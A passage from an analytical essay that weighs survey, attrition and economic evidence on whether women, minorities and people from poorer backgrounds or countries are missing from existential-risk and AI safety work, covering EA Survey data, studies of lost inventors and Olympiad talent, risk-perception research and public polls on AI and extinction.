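These are plausible reasons to turn down a job, and employers could address most of them. But Wise chose organisations that already had a problem, and she doubts that her interviews led to useful changes in most cases. She does not report how many women left or declined for these reasons, or where they went, so some may have joined other AI safety organisations, which would not reduce the field's workforce.

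CEA began a larger project in December 2022. Catherine Low (2023), in *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, wrote that she was saddened by the "lost impact" from bad experiences, but that her team was open to finding that things were not that bad overall. The team did about 40 interviews with women and non-binary people and shared its findings with organisations and local groups. It had not published them when Wise wrote in March 2025, so outsiders can't use them to judge how much work the movement has lost.

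### Whether women leave sooner

In both the 2022 and 2024 EA Surveys, women made up a larger share of people who joined recently than of those who joined long ago. This could mean that the movement now recruits more women, or that women leave faster than men.

Suppose 50 women and 50 men join every year, and 20% of the women and 10% of the men leave each year. After four years, about 20 women and 33 men remain of each year's intake, so women make up 38% of that cohort and half of the newest one. Now suppose instead that men and women leave at the same rate, but women were 38% of those who joined four years ago and are half of those who join today. A single survey would show the same percentages in both cases.

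Surveying the same cohort twice would distinguish attrition from recruitment. If women leave faster than men, their share of the people who joined in 2020, for example, should fall from one survey to the next. Rethink Priorities made this comparison with its surveys up to 2022 and found no significant difference in dropout between men and women. Wise's reading of the 2024 data also points towards recruitment, since she notes that the newest members that year were more evenly split between men and women than the newest members in 2022. Neither group had had much time to leave, so attrition probably explains little of that change, although a difference in who answered the survey might explain it.

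Women were less likely than men to return to events run by EA London, the movement's London group. The group counted who came between June 2016 and March 2018, guessing gender mainly from names. In that period, 681 men and 601 women came at least once, and 31% of the men came back for another event, compared with 20% of the women. Only 12 women came seven times or more, compared with 44 men. With this many people, the difference in return rates is very unlikely to be due to chance.

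The two results are compatible. Someone who goes to one talk and never returns is unlikely to fill in a long survey about effective altruism, so the EA Survey would not count her as having joined. Women may drop out faster than men at the beginning and at about the same rate later on. If so, efforts to keep women should concentrate on the first few contacts. But London is one city, and the records are old. Attendance is also a poor measure of work on existential risk, since a woman who hears one lecture and then takes a job in pandemic preparedness contributes more to that work than a man who attends 20 pub socials.

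People with jobs in the movement seem to leave much less often. CEA looked up 129 people who had said at a 2020 conference that they worked for effective altruist organisations. About a year later, about six seemed to have left such work and stopped engaging with CEA's projects. That is too few to compare women with men.

Small differences in leaving rates would still matter over time. If each year *e* people join a field and a fraction *a* of its workers leaves, the workforce eventually settles at *e*/*a*. If ten women join each year, the field would eventually have 100 women at a leaving rate of 10%, and 80 at a rate of 12.5%. The total workforce would be 20 people smaller only if nobody else filled those places. If others did fill them, the field would still lose the experience of the women who left and the time spent training their replacements.

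Science in general has better data, because researchers can follow careers through publication records. *Mapping the Gender Attrition Gap in Academic Psychology* (2025) attributes gender inequality in that discipline more to women leaving sooner than to recruitment. The attrition gap was widest early in careers and remained after the analysts accounted for publication records and other career factors. Kwiek (2024) estimated the share of each starting cohort of scientists still publishing after each year, and found that the difference between men and women was shrinking across science as a whole but varied greatly between disciplines and generations. Neither result transfers directly to existential risk, because the field draws on several disciplines and people often move into policy jobs and stop publishing while continuing the same work.

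### Reasons for pulling back

People who are dissatisfied with effective altruism give identity as one reason among several. At the end of 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 398 people in the movement, of whom 304 gave reasons for being dissatisfied. The reasons they most often rated very important were how the movement chooses its causes (22%), its leadership (20%), problems of justice, equity, inclusion and diversity (19%), and scandals (18%). Diversity and inclusion came first, at 38%, when reasons of any importance were counted. That figure includes a few people who thought the movement paid too much attention to the subject. It is probably too high for the movement as a whole, because many respondents came through a forum post that also advertised a survey on harassment.

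About 16% cited too much focus on AI, existential risk or the long-term future as very important. If these people leave effective altruism to work on malaria, existential risk work loses few or no hours. Dissatisfied people also don't necessarily stop working. Over the previous year, 39% of respondents had become less engaged and 29% more engaged, but only 4% had stopped working on effective altruist projects altogether. Almost a third had stopped calling their work "EA" but still promoted the same ideas.

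In 2018, EA London held separate focus groups with four men and three women, including the organiser, to find out why people came to its events and why they stayed away. Both groups complained about lack of time, repetitive conversations and feeling badly informed. The women stressed time more. They also described occasional sexual harassment and discomfort with anti-feminist views, but said these were not a major factor in whether they attended. EA London had chosen these women because they attended more than almost any others, so women who came once and never returned might have answered differently.

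Harassment is the most serious reported reason. In February 2023, TIME published women's accounts of harassment in effective altruism. One woman described a community in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members seemed to work, live and sleep together. When friendships, housing and jobs overlap this much, a woman who wants to avoid one man may also have to give up her work.

Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, doubts that the movement is worse than other communities. He cites the roughly 19 cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's community health team reported in one year, in a community of thousands, and judges that three to six clearly involved sexual misconduct. But reported cases are a minimum. In the comments on Low's plan, several people worried that victims would keep quiet if they thought CEA weighed a complaint against the value of the accused person's work. Low's team replied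 that this value would make no difference for serious offences such as assault.

Even if Young is right about the rate of harassment, it could still reduce the amount of work the field gets done. If five women a year leave AI safety because of harassment, the field loses their work even if law firms and universities are just as bad. The comparison with other workplaces matters for explaining why women are scarcer in alignment research than among computer science PhDs. Harassment can help explain that gap only if it is more common in the field than in the other places where those graduates work, or more likely to make them leave.

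## Whether the missing people include able researchers who never got the chance

Premise 2, that the missing people could do the work, is largely about people who never encountered the field, such as a girl who was good at mathematics but left school at fourteen, or a graduate who never learned that preventing pandemics is a paid job. Nobody has studied such people in connection with existential risk, but economists have studied lost talent in invention, mathematics and the American workforce.

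### Inventors in the United States

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, linked US patent records to tax returns for 1.2 million inventors. They counted anyone named as an inventor on a patent or patent application. Because parents list their children on tax returns, the researchers could also match 16.4 million people born between 1980 and 1984 to their parents' incomes. Of the children whose parents were in the top 1% of incomes, 8 in 1,000 had become inventors by 2014, ten times the rate among children whose parents had below-median incomes.

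The richer children might have been more able, so that gap doesn't prove that talent went to waste. The economists used the test scores of about 430,000 children who had attended New York City's public schools. Of these, 1.93 in 1,000 children from the richest fifth of families became inventors, compared with 0.52 in 1,000 of the rest. When the economists gave extra weight to high scorers among the poorer children, so that both groups had the same spread of third-grade maths scores (at age eight or nine), the poorer children's rate rose to 0.96 in 1,000. Early maths scores explained 31% of the gap between richer and poorer children, less than 10% of the gap between Black and white children, and 2.4% of the gap between girls and boys.

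The main objection is that a maths test at age eight is a poor measure of the ability to invent. By eighth grade, scores explained 48% of the income gap. Poorer children may fall behind because they have worse schools, or later tests may be better at detecting ability that was there all along. Bell and colleagues accept that the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. The sample also contained only 452 inventors.

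A Finnish study that used a different measure of ability, IQ, points the same way. In *The social origins of inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) found that a high IQ raised a person's chance of becoming an inventor more if the father had a high income. They read this as a sign that some talented people from poorer families end up in other work. But IQ scores partly reflect upbringing too.

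Bell and colleagues therefore looked for a direct effect of childhood surroundings. The US patent office sorts inventions into 445 narrow classes. Nearly 1 in 1,000 children of inventors patented in the same class as their father, while fewer than 0.2 in 1,000 patented in the most similar other class. Children are unlikely to inherit a gift for amplifiers but not for antennas, so the economists attribute the difference to exposure to inventors.

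Neighbours had a similar effect. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing. Those who grew up in Minneapolis, where many companies make medical devices, were especially likely to patent in that field. Girls were more likely to grow up to patent in a particular technology class if more women in their area did, but the number of men patenting in that class made no difference. By these estimates, moving a child from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 17% to 50%.

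Some of this could be diversion from one field to another. A child who grows up among amplifier engineers may invent amplifiers when she would otherwise have invented antennas, which leaves the number of inventors unchanged. But diversion can't be the whole explanation, because Bell and colleagues report in a later version of the study that children whose families moved to a high-innovation area were more likely to become inventors of any kind. Diversion also helps a small field when people move into it. Someone who models epidemics instead of share prices adds hours to pandemic prevention, even if the total number of modellers stays the same.

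### How many more inventors there could be

The study's best-known figure is that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from lower-income families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. The multiple is four because those men patent at 4.06 times the average rate.

The same calculation can be done for existential risk. The United States and Britain produce about 60% of the publications on catastrophic risk with about 5% of the world's population, so the literature would be 12 times as large if the rest of the world matched their rate per person. Like the earlier figure, this measures inequality and is not a forecast, because it ignores differences in schooling, language, funding and interest.

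More cautious estimates are smaller. If the poorer children in the New York data had invented at the richer children's rate, the city's schools would have produced 2.4 times as many inventors. If only the part of the gap that third-grade scores don't explain had closed, the number would have roughly doubled. Using eighth-grade scores instead, it would have been about 1.7 times as large. Even the two estimates that adjust for scores are somewhat too high, because the unexplained gap is widest among top scorers and fewer of the poorer children were top scorers.

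Bell and colleagues estimate that if girls had as much contact with female inventors as boys have with male ones, women would invent at 2.64 times their current rate. Women made up 18% of the inventors born in 1980, so this would increase the total number of inventors by about 30%.

All these figures depend on there being work for the newcomers. In the economists' model of careers, the rewards for inventing stay the same however many people become inventors. But people at companies with more than 100 employees file 70% of patents, so those companies would have to hire many more inventors for the figures to hold.

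### Mathematical Olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which each country enters up to six school pupils. All contestants attempt the same six problems, so their scores can be compared across countries. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and recorded their doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics.

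The scores predicted later success. Each additional point, out of a possible 42, was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics and 2.6% more publications. But contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% less and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score in the same year. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, a large difference given that only about 22% of all contestants earned one.

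To estimate the total loss, Agarwal and Gaule multiplied the shortfall for each group of countries by that group's share of the contestants:

0.11 × 34% + 0.23 × 19% + 0.18 × 8% ≈ 10%

The three terms are for low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. The contestants would thus have published about 10% more and received 17% more citations if all of them had been as productive as those from rich countries.

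Holding scores equal rules out the simplest explanation, that the contestants from poor countries were worse at mathematics, but it doesn't show that a barrier stopped them. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that pupils in poorer countries may enter such contests to get into a good university rather than out of love for the subject, or may train harder for them, so that the same score reflects less ability. Some may also have chosen careers that paid better. The economists searched for the medallists online and found no sign that those from poorer countries were more likely to work in other academic subjects or in visible jobs in industry, so it remains unclear what they did instead.

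The 10% loss and the possible quadrupling aren't directly comparable, because the two studies start at different points in life. The contestants had already had good teaching and won a place on a national team. Most of the loss probably happens earlier. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population, but they supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. The limit of six per team hides part of the imbalance, since India can enter no more pupils than Luxembourg.

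### The American workforce since 1960

In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) studied the effects of falling barriers across a whole economy. White men made up 94% of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62% in 2010. The relative innate talents of white men and other groups are unlikely to have changed in those 50 years, so many women and Black men in 1960 must have been in jobs that made poor use of their talents.

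In the economists' model, each person has a different talent for each occupation and chooses the one with the greatest reward. Leaving out some terms, the share of a group that chooses occupation *i* is

pᵢ = rᵢ^θ / (r₁^θ + r₂^θ + …), where rᵢ = pay × liking ÷ barrier

The barrier combines discrimination at work with obstacles to education and training. θ is higher when a person's talents vary less between occupations, and it is set to 2 in the main version of the model. With θ at 2, doubling the barrier that women face in law halves their reward there and cuts the ratio of women in law to women in any other occupation to a quarter of its previous level.

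A shortage of women in law could mean that they faced barriers or that they disliked law. Hsieh and colleagues use pay to tell these apart. If women had disliked law, firms would have had to pay relatively well to attract the few who joined. In 1980, young white women were 64 times as likely as young white men to be secretaries and a quarter as likely to be lawyers. Yet the pay gap between women and men was almost the same in both jobs, which suggests that barriers mattered more than tastes.

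In the main version of the model, falling barriers account for about 41% of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. Fewer obstacles to education and training alone would have accounted for 36%, and less discrimination at work alone for 8%.

These numbers depend on how people choose their jobs. If everyone is equally good at every job and chooses by taste alone, falling barriers explain less than 6% of the growth, or about 20% when changing preferences are included. Hsieh and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of people choose this way, which puts the share of growth explained at 37%. The model also allows for knock-on effects, which the estimate for inventors does not. The economy gained overall, but as women and Black men entered skilled jobs, some white men moved to worse-paid ones, and white men's wages ended up about 11% lower than they would otherwise have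 been.

Part of that gain came from women moving from unpaid work at home into paid jobs. Falling barriers explain a smaller share, 24%, of the growth in output per worker. This distinction would not matter for existential risk work, because a recruit's hours would be new to the field whether she came from the home or from another job.

This is strong evidence that a rich country shut out able people on a huge scale within living memory, but weaker evidence about how many are still shut out. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that removing the barriers that remained in 2010 would raise output by 9.9%. That figure covers only women and Black men in the United States, so it excludes, for example, engineers in India and white Americans from poor families.

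### How able the missing people are

Models of this kind imply that barriers mostly keep out weaker candidates. If becoming an inventor is harder for women than for men, only women who expect to do very well will try, so female inventors should be better than male ones on average. But Bell and colleagues found that inventors who were women, from minorities or from lower-income families were no more likely than others to have highly cited patents, and they earned no more.

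A lack of exposure would explain this. If girls who never meet an inventor don't consider becoming one, however good they would be at it, the field loses great and mediocre inventors equally. The missing people would then include some who would have made outstanding discoveries, the study's "lost Einsteins". But Bell and colleagues note that discrimination could produce the same pattern if it also made people less productive after they became inventors.

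Citations may also be an unfair measure. *Climbing the Ivory Tower* (Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues, 2024) found that American academics from poorer families published as much as others on average but received less recognition, including fewer citations. If something similar happens with patents, inventors from poorer families may be doing better work than their citation counts suggest. The averages also hide that academics from poorer families were more likely to publish nothing and more likely to have outstanding records.

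These disagreements are about how able the missing people are, and they matter most where the number of positions is fixed, so that each newcomer replaces someone. On either view, many of the missing people could do competent work.

### Class and childcare after the doctorate

*Climbing the Ivory Tower*, a study by Abramitzky and colleagues of 46,139 academics over nearly seven decades, found that fewer than 5% came from the poorest fifth of families and about half from the richest fifth. These proportions hardly changed over time. The figures don't compare people of equal ability, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is lost talent.

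Data on people who already have doctorates come closer to answering this question. RFBerlin's *Why Class Background Matters for Professional Success* uses a US government survey of tens of thousands of people with doctorates in the sciences and social sciences, carried out between 1993 and 2021, and measures class by their parents' education. A summary of the same research from the Stone Center (2026), a centre for the study of inequality in New York, reports a large class gap in how far people progress in tenure-track jobs. Everyone in the survey had completed a doctorate, so an inability to do research is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

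Education seems to narrow the class gap in invention without closing it. Bell and colleagues looked at the ten colleges whose students most often become inventors. They found that 7.1% of students from the top 1% of families by income did so, compared with 4.0% of those from below-median families. The richer students were almost twice as likely to invent, a much smaller gap than the tenfold one in the whole population.

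Some barriers have little to do with upbringing. *Scientist Mothers Working in Childcare Deserts Are Less Likely to Attain Tenure* (2026) examined the careers of American scientists working in areas with too little childcare. The association in the title may not be causal, since universities in such areas may differ in other ways that affect tenure. But a scientist who misses out on tenure for lack of childcare already has years of training that another employer could use immediately.

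### What transfers to existential risk

These findings apply best to technical work on AI safety, which uses much the same skills as mathematics and invention. They apply less well to persuading a health ministry to stockpile masks or negotiating limits on missiles, because maths scores are weak evidence of who would be good at those tasks, and none of these studies measured the relevant skills another way.

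They also count output, but manpower is measured in hours. An Olympiad contestant from Vietnam who teaches mathematics full time may publish nothing, but she spends as many hours on the subject as a professor does. A similar count for existential risk would be even less reliable, because much of the work is never published in a journal and success often means that nothing happens.

The field is so small that India alone already has far more AI researchers than it could employ, and the field doesn't need undiscovered geniuses to fill its posts. So the short-run version of premise 2, that some of the missing people could start soon, is easy to accept for technical work and hardly depends on the studies of lost talent.

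Those studies mainly support the long-run claim that many more people could have done the work if they had grown up differently. A programme that acted on this by helping nine-year-olds would take nearly 30 years to have much effect, because inventors most often file patents at about 38. That might be worthwhile for preventing nuclear war, which could remain a danger for centuries, but it would do little about AI if the most dangerous period comes within ten years.

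Exposure may also work differently in existential risk research because the field is so young. Hardly any children, rich or poor, grow up near someone who works in it. Most people probably first encounter the idea of existential risk online or at university, but Bell and colleagues measured exposure only in childhood. If contact in early adulthood has a similar effect, concentrating jobs in a few cities and recruiting at highly ranked universities would exclude many able people. Trials that change who has such contact can test this effect directly.

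Work on existential risk also differs from invention in how much it depends on moral concern. A company can hire an engineer to improve an amplifier whether or not she thinks amplifiers matter. Organisations that work on existential risk often look for people who already care about it, and some of their staff have given up better-paid jobs to join. Two people with the same ability and exposure might therefore make different choices, and patent data can't show how often that would happen.

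Nobody has taken people with equal scores on a relevant test and compared how many of each sex, class and country later worked on existential risk. The underrepresented groups very probably include many capable people, but without that comparison we can't say how many of them the field has lost.

Researchers could start cheaply with Olympiad contestants, whose names and scores are public. They could check which contestants later published papers on AI safety and catastrophic risk, and compare contestants from rich and poor countries who had the same score. Fellowships that give all applicants the same test could similarly follow everyone who took it, including those they rejected. The Olympiad comparison would be most informative about technical work, and the fellowship data would still exclude anyone who had never heard of the field.

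## Whether underrepresented groups care less or more about existential risks

Premise 3 is that the people missing from the field would want to do the work. Polls can show how many people worry about a risk, support policies against it or rank it above other problems, but someone can do all of these without wanting to spend a career on it. Most adults worry about cancer, for example, but very few become oncologists. Evidence about worry is much easier to find than evidence about careers.

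### Risk perception and white men

In American surveys, men tend to judge risks as lower than women do, and white people as lower than people of colour do. *Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane et al., 2000) examined this "white male effect" with a new national survey. Earlier research had traced the effect mainly to the 30% of white men who judged risks to be extremely low. White men also differed from other groups in the new survey, though the pattern was more complicated.

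Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) analysed the same survey further in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*. Between September 1997 and February 1998, interviewers telephoned about 1,200 adults, including extra Black, Hispanic and Asian respondents. They asked respondents to rate the risk that each of 19 hazards posed to the American public, on a four-point scale from almost no risk to high risk. White men gave lower ratings than the other groups for 18 of the 19 hazards.

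The 48% of white men with the lowest scores accounted for the difference. Without them, white men's average matched everyone else's. The low-scoring men were richer, better educated and more conservative than other respondents. More than half of them disagreed that the world needs a more equal distribution of wealth, compared with a quarter of other respondents.

Most of the hazards were things like pesticides, lead paint and nuclear waste, and women who worry more than men about these may not worry more about engineered viruses. The closest to an existential risk was asteroids, which respondents rated among the three least risky items, along with vaccines and mobile phones. The results therefore may not show that the groups missing from existential risk work care more about it than the group that dominates it.

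Whether racial and gender gaps in perceived risk extend to existential risks depends on what causes them. Satterfield and colleagues thought that people who feel vulnerable to harm might see more danger everywhere. About half of the non-white respondents agreed that they often felt discriminated against, compared with about a fifth of white respondents, and people who agreed gave all 19 hazards higher risk ratings. When the researchers controlled for feelings of vulnerability and beliefs about environmental injustice, the association between race and risk ratings fell by more than half, from a standardised coefficient of 0.22 to 0.10. The association with gender fell only from 0.28 to 0.24. These feelings and beliefs therefore seem to explain much of the racial gap but little of the gap between men and women.

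In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) offer another explanation. They argue that people accept or dismiss warnings in ways that protect the kind of society they favour. White men who favour hierarchy and individualism would then be sceptical of warnings that threaten an activity central to their identity. In a study of 1,800 people, the effects of gender and race on risk perception depended on these worldviews, as the theory predicts. Kahan and colleagues accept that feeling politically powerless also plays some part.

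If they are right, the gap should vary by hazard. A factory owner might dismiss warnings about pollution because they imply that he does harm, but take an asteroid seriously because nobody is to blame for it. The white male effect would then be a poor guide to how people view existential risks in general, and it would be better to ask them about those risks directly.

### Polls about extinction

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll of 1,128 American citizens. Respondents could choose up to three things from a list as "the most likely to cause human extinction". The table shows the percentage of each group that chose each leading answer.

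| | Men | Women | White | Black | Hispanic | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 57 | 52 | 57 | 45 | 50 | 48 | 59 | 58 |
| Climate change | 33 | 35 | 33 | 34 | 43 | 29 | 38 | 37 |
| A pandemic | 24 | 27 | 25 | 39 | 25 | 28 | 27 | 26 |
| An asteroid | 27 | 17 | 22 | 11 | 24 | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| Robots or AI | 16 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 21 |
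| Don't know | 9 | 11 | 7 | 21 | 11 | 14 | 8 | 6 |

The margin of error is 3.8 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each group. By a rough calculation, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of at least about 6 to 8 points between men and women, or about 9 to 12 between Black and white respondents. The only gender gap in the table that is clearly large enough is for asteroids, which men chose more often. Black respondents chose pandemics more often than white respondents did, and were three times as likely to say they didn't know.

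So the white male effect doesn't appear here, but the question isn't a direct test of it. Respondents picked the causes of extinction they thought most likely, and someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still pick nuclear war as the most likely cause. Because people could choose only three causes, a group that often picks one has fewer choices left for the others.

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 adults in Britain to write down, rather than choose from a list, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. Men were more likely than women to mention nuclear weapons and less likely to mention climate change. Men also mentioned AI slightly more often, but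 the true difference could easily be zero. People with more education were more likely to mention nuclear weapons, but education made little difference for the other three risks.

Neither poll gives much reason to think that women find extinction less plausible than men do. Women and men differ more over which danger comes to mind, but the danger people name also depends on how the pollster asks. In an earlier British poll that offered a list, about 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people find the danger plausible only once someone mentions it, or think they would look silly for raising it themselves.

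### Worry about AI

Men and women differ more on questions about AI in general. In the YouGov poll, 34% of men and 16% of women felt positive about AI, although almost equal shares thought it was among the most likely causes of extinction. Women's greater dislike of AI must therefore have other causes, such as its effects on work, schools or art. Women were also much less likely to say they understood AI issues at least fairly well (44%, compared with 68% of men).

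Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel (margin of error 1.8 points). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Among adults under 30, from whom a young field recruits many of its members, the share rose from 31% to 55%. Other Pew figures, reported by The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, show that 68% of women and 58% of men think AI is moving too fast.

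Views of AI also vary with income and education. In a Fox News poll from April 2026, 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters, and 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable view. In another Fox News poll, voters with a degree were at least ten percentage points more likely than those without one to call AI a good thing in every area the pollsters asked about, including society and their own mental health.

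Dislike of AI is a poor measure of concern about existential risk. People who expect AI to take their jobs have a good reason to dislike it that is unrelated to extinction, and McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. In the YouGov poll, the richest households were the most positive about AI and also the most likely to name it as a cause of extinction, although the difference in the extinction answers could be due to chance.

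In a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). The figure was roughly half in the United States, Australia, Italy, Greece and Brazil. Americans, who are heavily overrepresented in existential risk research, were therefore among the most worried of those surveyed. This is weak evidence that people in many other countries would be less drawn to work on AI's risks. But across the countries surveyed, women and people with less education were especially likely to be concerned, so a lack of concern about AI is unlikely to explain why both groups are scarce in the field.

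### Support for policies and the ranking of problems

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published in September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A larger share, 86%, wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

With national support at 86%, support within any large group cannot have been much lower. Women are about half of all adults, so even if every man supported the standards, at least 72% of women must have supported them too, and the same holds for men. Support could have been much lower in a smaller group. If Black adults are about an eighth of the population, all of them could have opposed the standards and national support could still have been 86%, although nothing suggests that they did.

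People can tell a pollster they support a policy without giving anything up, even if they hardly ever think about the problem. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely and did not rank AI that high.

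By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected AI to end humanity and ranked AI among their top two issues, or roughly 7% of those who expected it. Among the other voters, 5% to 6% ranked AI in their top two. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat it as a leading issue. So even if some groups worried much more than others, worry would be a weak guide to which groups want to work on the problem.

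Jain thinks that voters treat the danger as theoretical because they don't see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could change quickly in a crisis. Among American liberals, it already has changed quickly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed (45% to 44%). The demographic make-up of liberals can't have changed nearly that much in three years, so a group's current views on AI may reflect recent politics more than any lasting difference in how much its members care about catastrophe.

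### Priorities within effective altruism

The EA Survey comes closer to measuring who would work on existential risk, because it asks people who already want to do good how they would divide the effective altruism movement's resources. In 2024, respondents gave an average of about 35% to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks), about 37% to people living now, and most of the rest to animals.

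Engagement with the movement was the strongest predictor of these priorities. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% for less engaged respondents. Being a man was only marginally associated with giving more to these causes, and being white made no substantial difference.

Earlier surveys help to explain the small gender gap. In *EA Survey 2020*, Moss and Schmiess compared how men and other respondents rated each cause, from 1 (no resources) to 5 (top priority). Among more engaged respondents, men rated longtermist causes no higher than other respondents did, so women in this group don't seem to care less about existential risk than men do. But women and non-binary people gave higher ratings than men to near-term causes, such as global poverty and mental health, at every level of engagement.

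Which causes people prefer still matters for manpower, because a person can give two causes the highest rating but can't work full-time on both. Elsey and Moss's report on the 2022 *EA Survey*, which about 3,000 people answered, combined the ratings into a measure of how far each person preferred longtermist causes to near-term ones. When the analysts considered all these factors together, men, white people, younger people and the more engaged had stronger preferences for longtermist causes, though the difference for white respondents was slight.

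As with satisfaction, a survey of people who chose to join the movement can miss a difference in the wider population. If 2 in 1,000 men and 1 in 1,000 women would put existential risk first, and only those people became highly engaged, engaged men and women would rate it identically, but men would outnumber women two to one. There could therefore be a large gender gap among the public even though there was none among engaged respondents in 2020.

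Selection can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. Women who worry about pandemics might mostly join public health agencies, while men with the same worry join effective altruist groups. Women in the movement would then seem less interested in existential risk than men, even though just as many women as men wanted to work on it.

The link between engagement and longtermism has the same problem. Deeper involvement may persuade people to care about the long term, or people who aren't persuaded may leave. A reader of the 2020 results suggested the second explanation, having known many people who lost interest as the movement turned towards the long term. One of the survey's organisers agreed that this was quite possible, since disagreement about causes was the second most common reason members gave for losing interest. But some people are persuaded after they join. Among members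 who had changed their main cause, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and most seemed to have moved towards the long-term future.

### Ideas that draw people to the field

Certain beliefs make people more likely to favour existential risk work, and if those beliefs are more common among men, a field that recruits people who hold them will attract more men. The 2022 survey asked about several such beliefs. Of its respondents, 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future matter most, and 66% agreed that it is fine to support projects with a low chance of success but a high impact. Only 37% said that they were roughly risk-neutral, meaning that they would take a gamble with the best average outcome even if it raised the chance of having no impact at all.

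Respondents who accepted one of these three ideas tended to accept the others and to favour longtermist causes. Men were more likely than other respondents to agree with all three. Being white had only a few small associations with the ideas, so these beliefs cannot explain most of the shortage of non-white people in the field.

The ideas were closely linked to support for work on AI but much more weakly linked to support for work on biosecurity and nuclear security. This fits the authorship figures, in which papers on pandemics and biotechnology came closest to having equal numbers of male and female authors. However, women's large share of epidemiology doctorates could explain that equally well.

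People can also work on AI without accepting these ideas. An engineer who expects dangerous AI within ten years can want to prevent it for the sake of her own children, without any view about the far future or the right attitude to gambles. If men accept the ideas more readily, an organisation that explains the danger only in those terms may lose women who would have accepted the simpler argument. We don't know how many, because the survey covers only people who found the movement's ideas attractive enough to join.

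### Whether immediate harms crowd out distant ones

A common explanation for underrepresentation in the field is that poverty and discrimination give people more urgent problems. Someone who may lose her home next month has good reason to worry about rent before engineered viruses, and a person whose neighbours suffer from police violence may think it wrong to spend a career on a disaster that might never happen. If this explains most of the underrepresentation, many people from these groups don't want to join the field, and better recruitment won't change their minds.

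Some evidence is consistent with the idea that poverty reduces concern about existential risks. In the YouGov poll, 48% of people with family incomes below $50,000 named nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction, about ten percentage points less than among richer people, and they also named climate change less often. But the poorer respondents were also about twice as likely to say they didn't know, so they may have heard or thought less about extinction without caring less about it. In the EA Survey, women supported near-term causes more than men did, which also fits this explanation, although most women in the movement aren't poor by world standards.

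Risk perception studies suggest that people don't have a fixed amount of worry. In Satterfield and colleagues' survey, people who felt discriminated against worried more than others about all 19 hazards, whereas a fixed amount would have left them with less worry for hazards unrelated to discrimination. The difference was small for natural disasters in general but larger for asteroids, which have nothing to do with discrimination. People who rated one hazard as risky also tended to rate the others as risky, and the 19 ratings formed a very consistent scale (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90, where 1 is the maximum). Some of that consistency may come from people who give high or low answers to everything.

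Income had almost no association with risk ratings once the researchers controlled for education, feelings of vulnerability and other factors. This doesn't quite show that poverty is irrelevant, because one of the vulnerability questions asked whether people like the respondent were benefiting from economic growth, so controlling for vulnerability also removed part of the effect of being poor.

Newer polls on AI also suggest that people can hold both kinds of concern. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. If both figures are 80%, at least 60% of adults gave both answers. In the 2022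 EA Survey, 26% of respondents gave their highest rating to both a longtermist cause and a near-term one.

However, respondents can give high ratings to as many problems as they like, whereas time, money and places in a list of top issues are limited. When the EA Survey's organisers asked people to divide 100% of the movement's resources, every point for existential risk had to come from something else. The claim that immediate harms crowd out distant ones is therefore wrong, or at least exaggerated, about what people worry about, but it could still be right about how they spend their time.

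A salaried job in pandemic prevention still meets people's immediate needs as well as any other job with the same salary. Those needs mainly make it harder to take the unpaid steps that come before such a job, such as reading, volunteering and travelling to conferences, so some of what looks like a lack of interest may belong under premise 4 instead.

### Wanting to do the work

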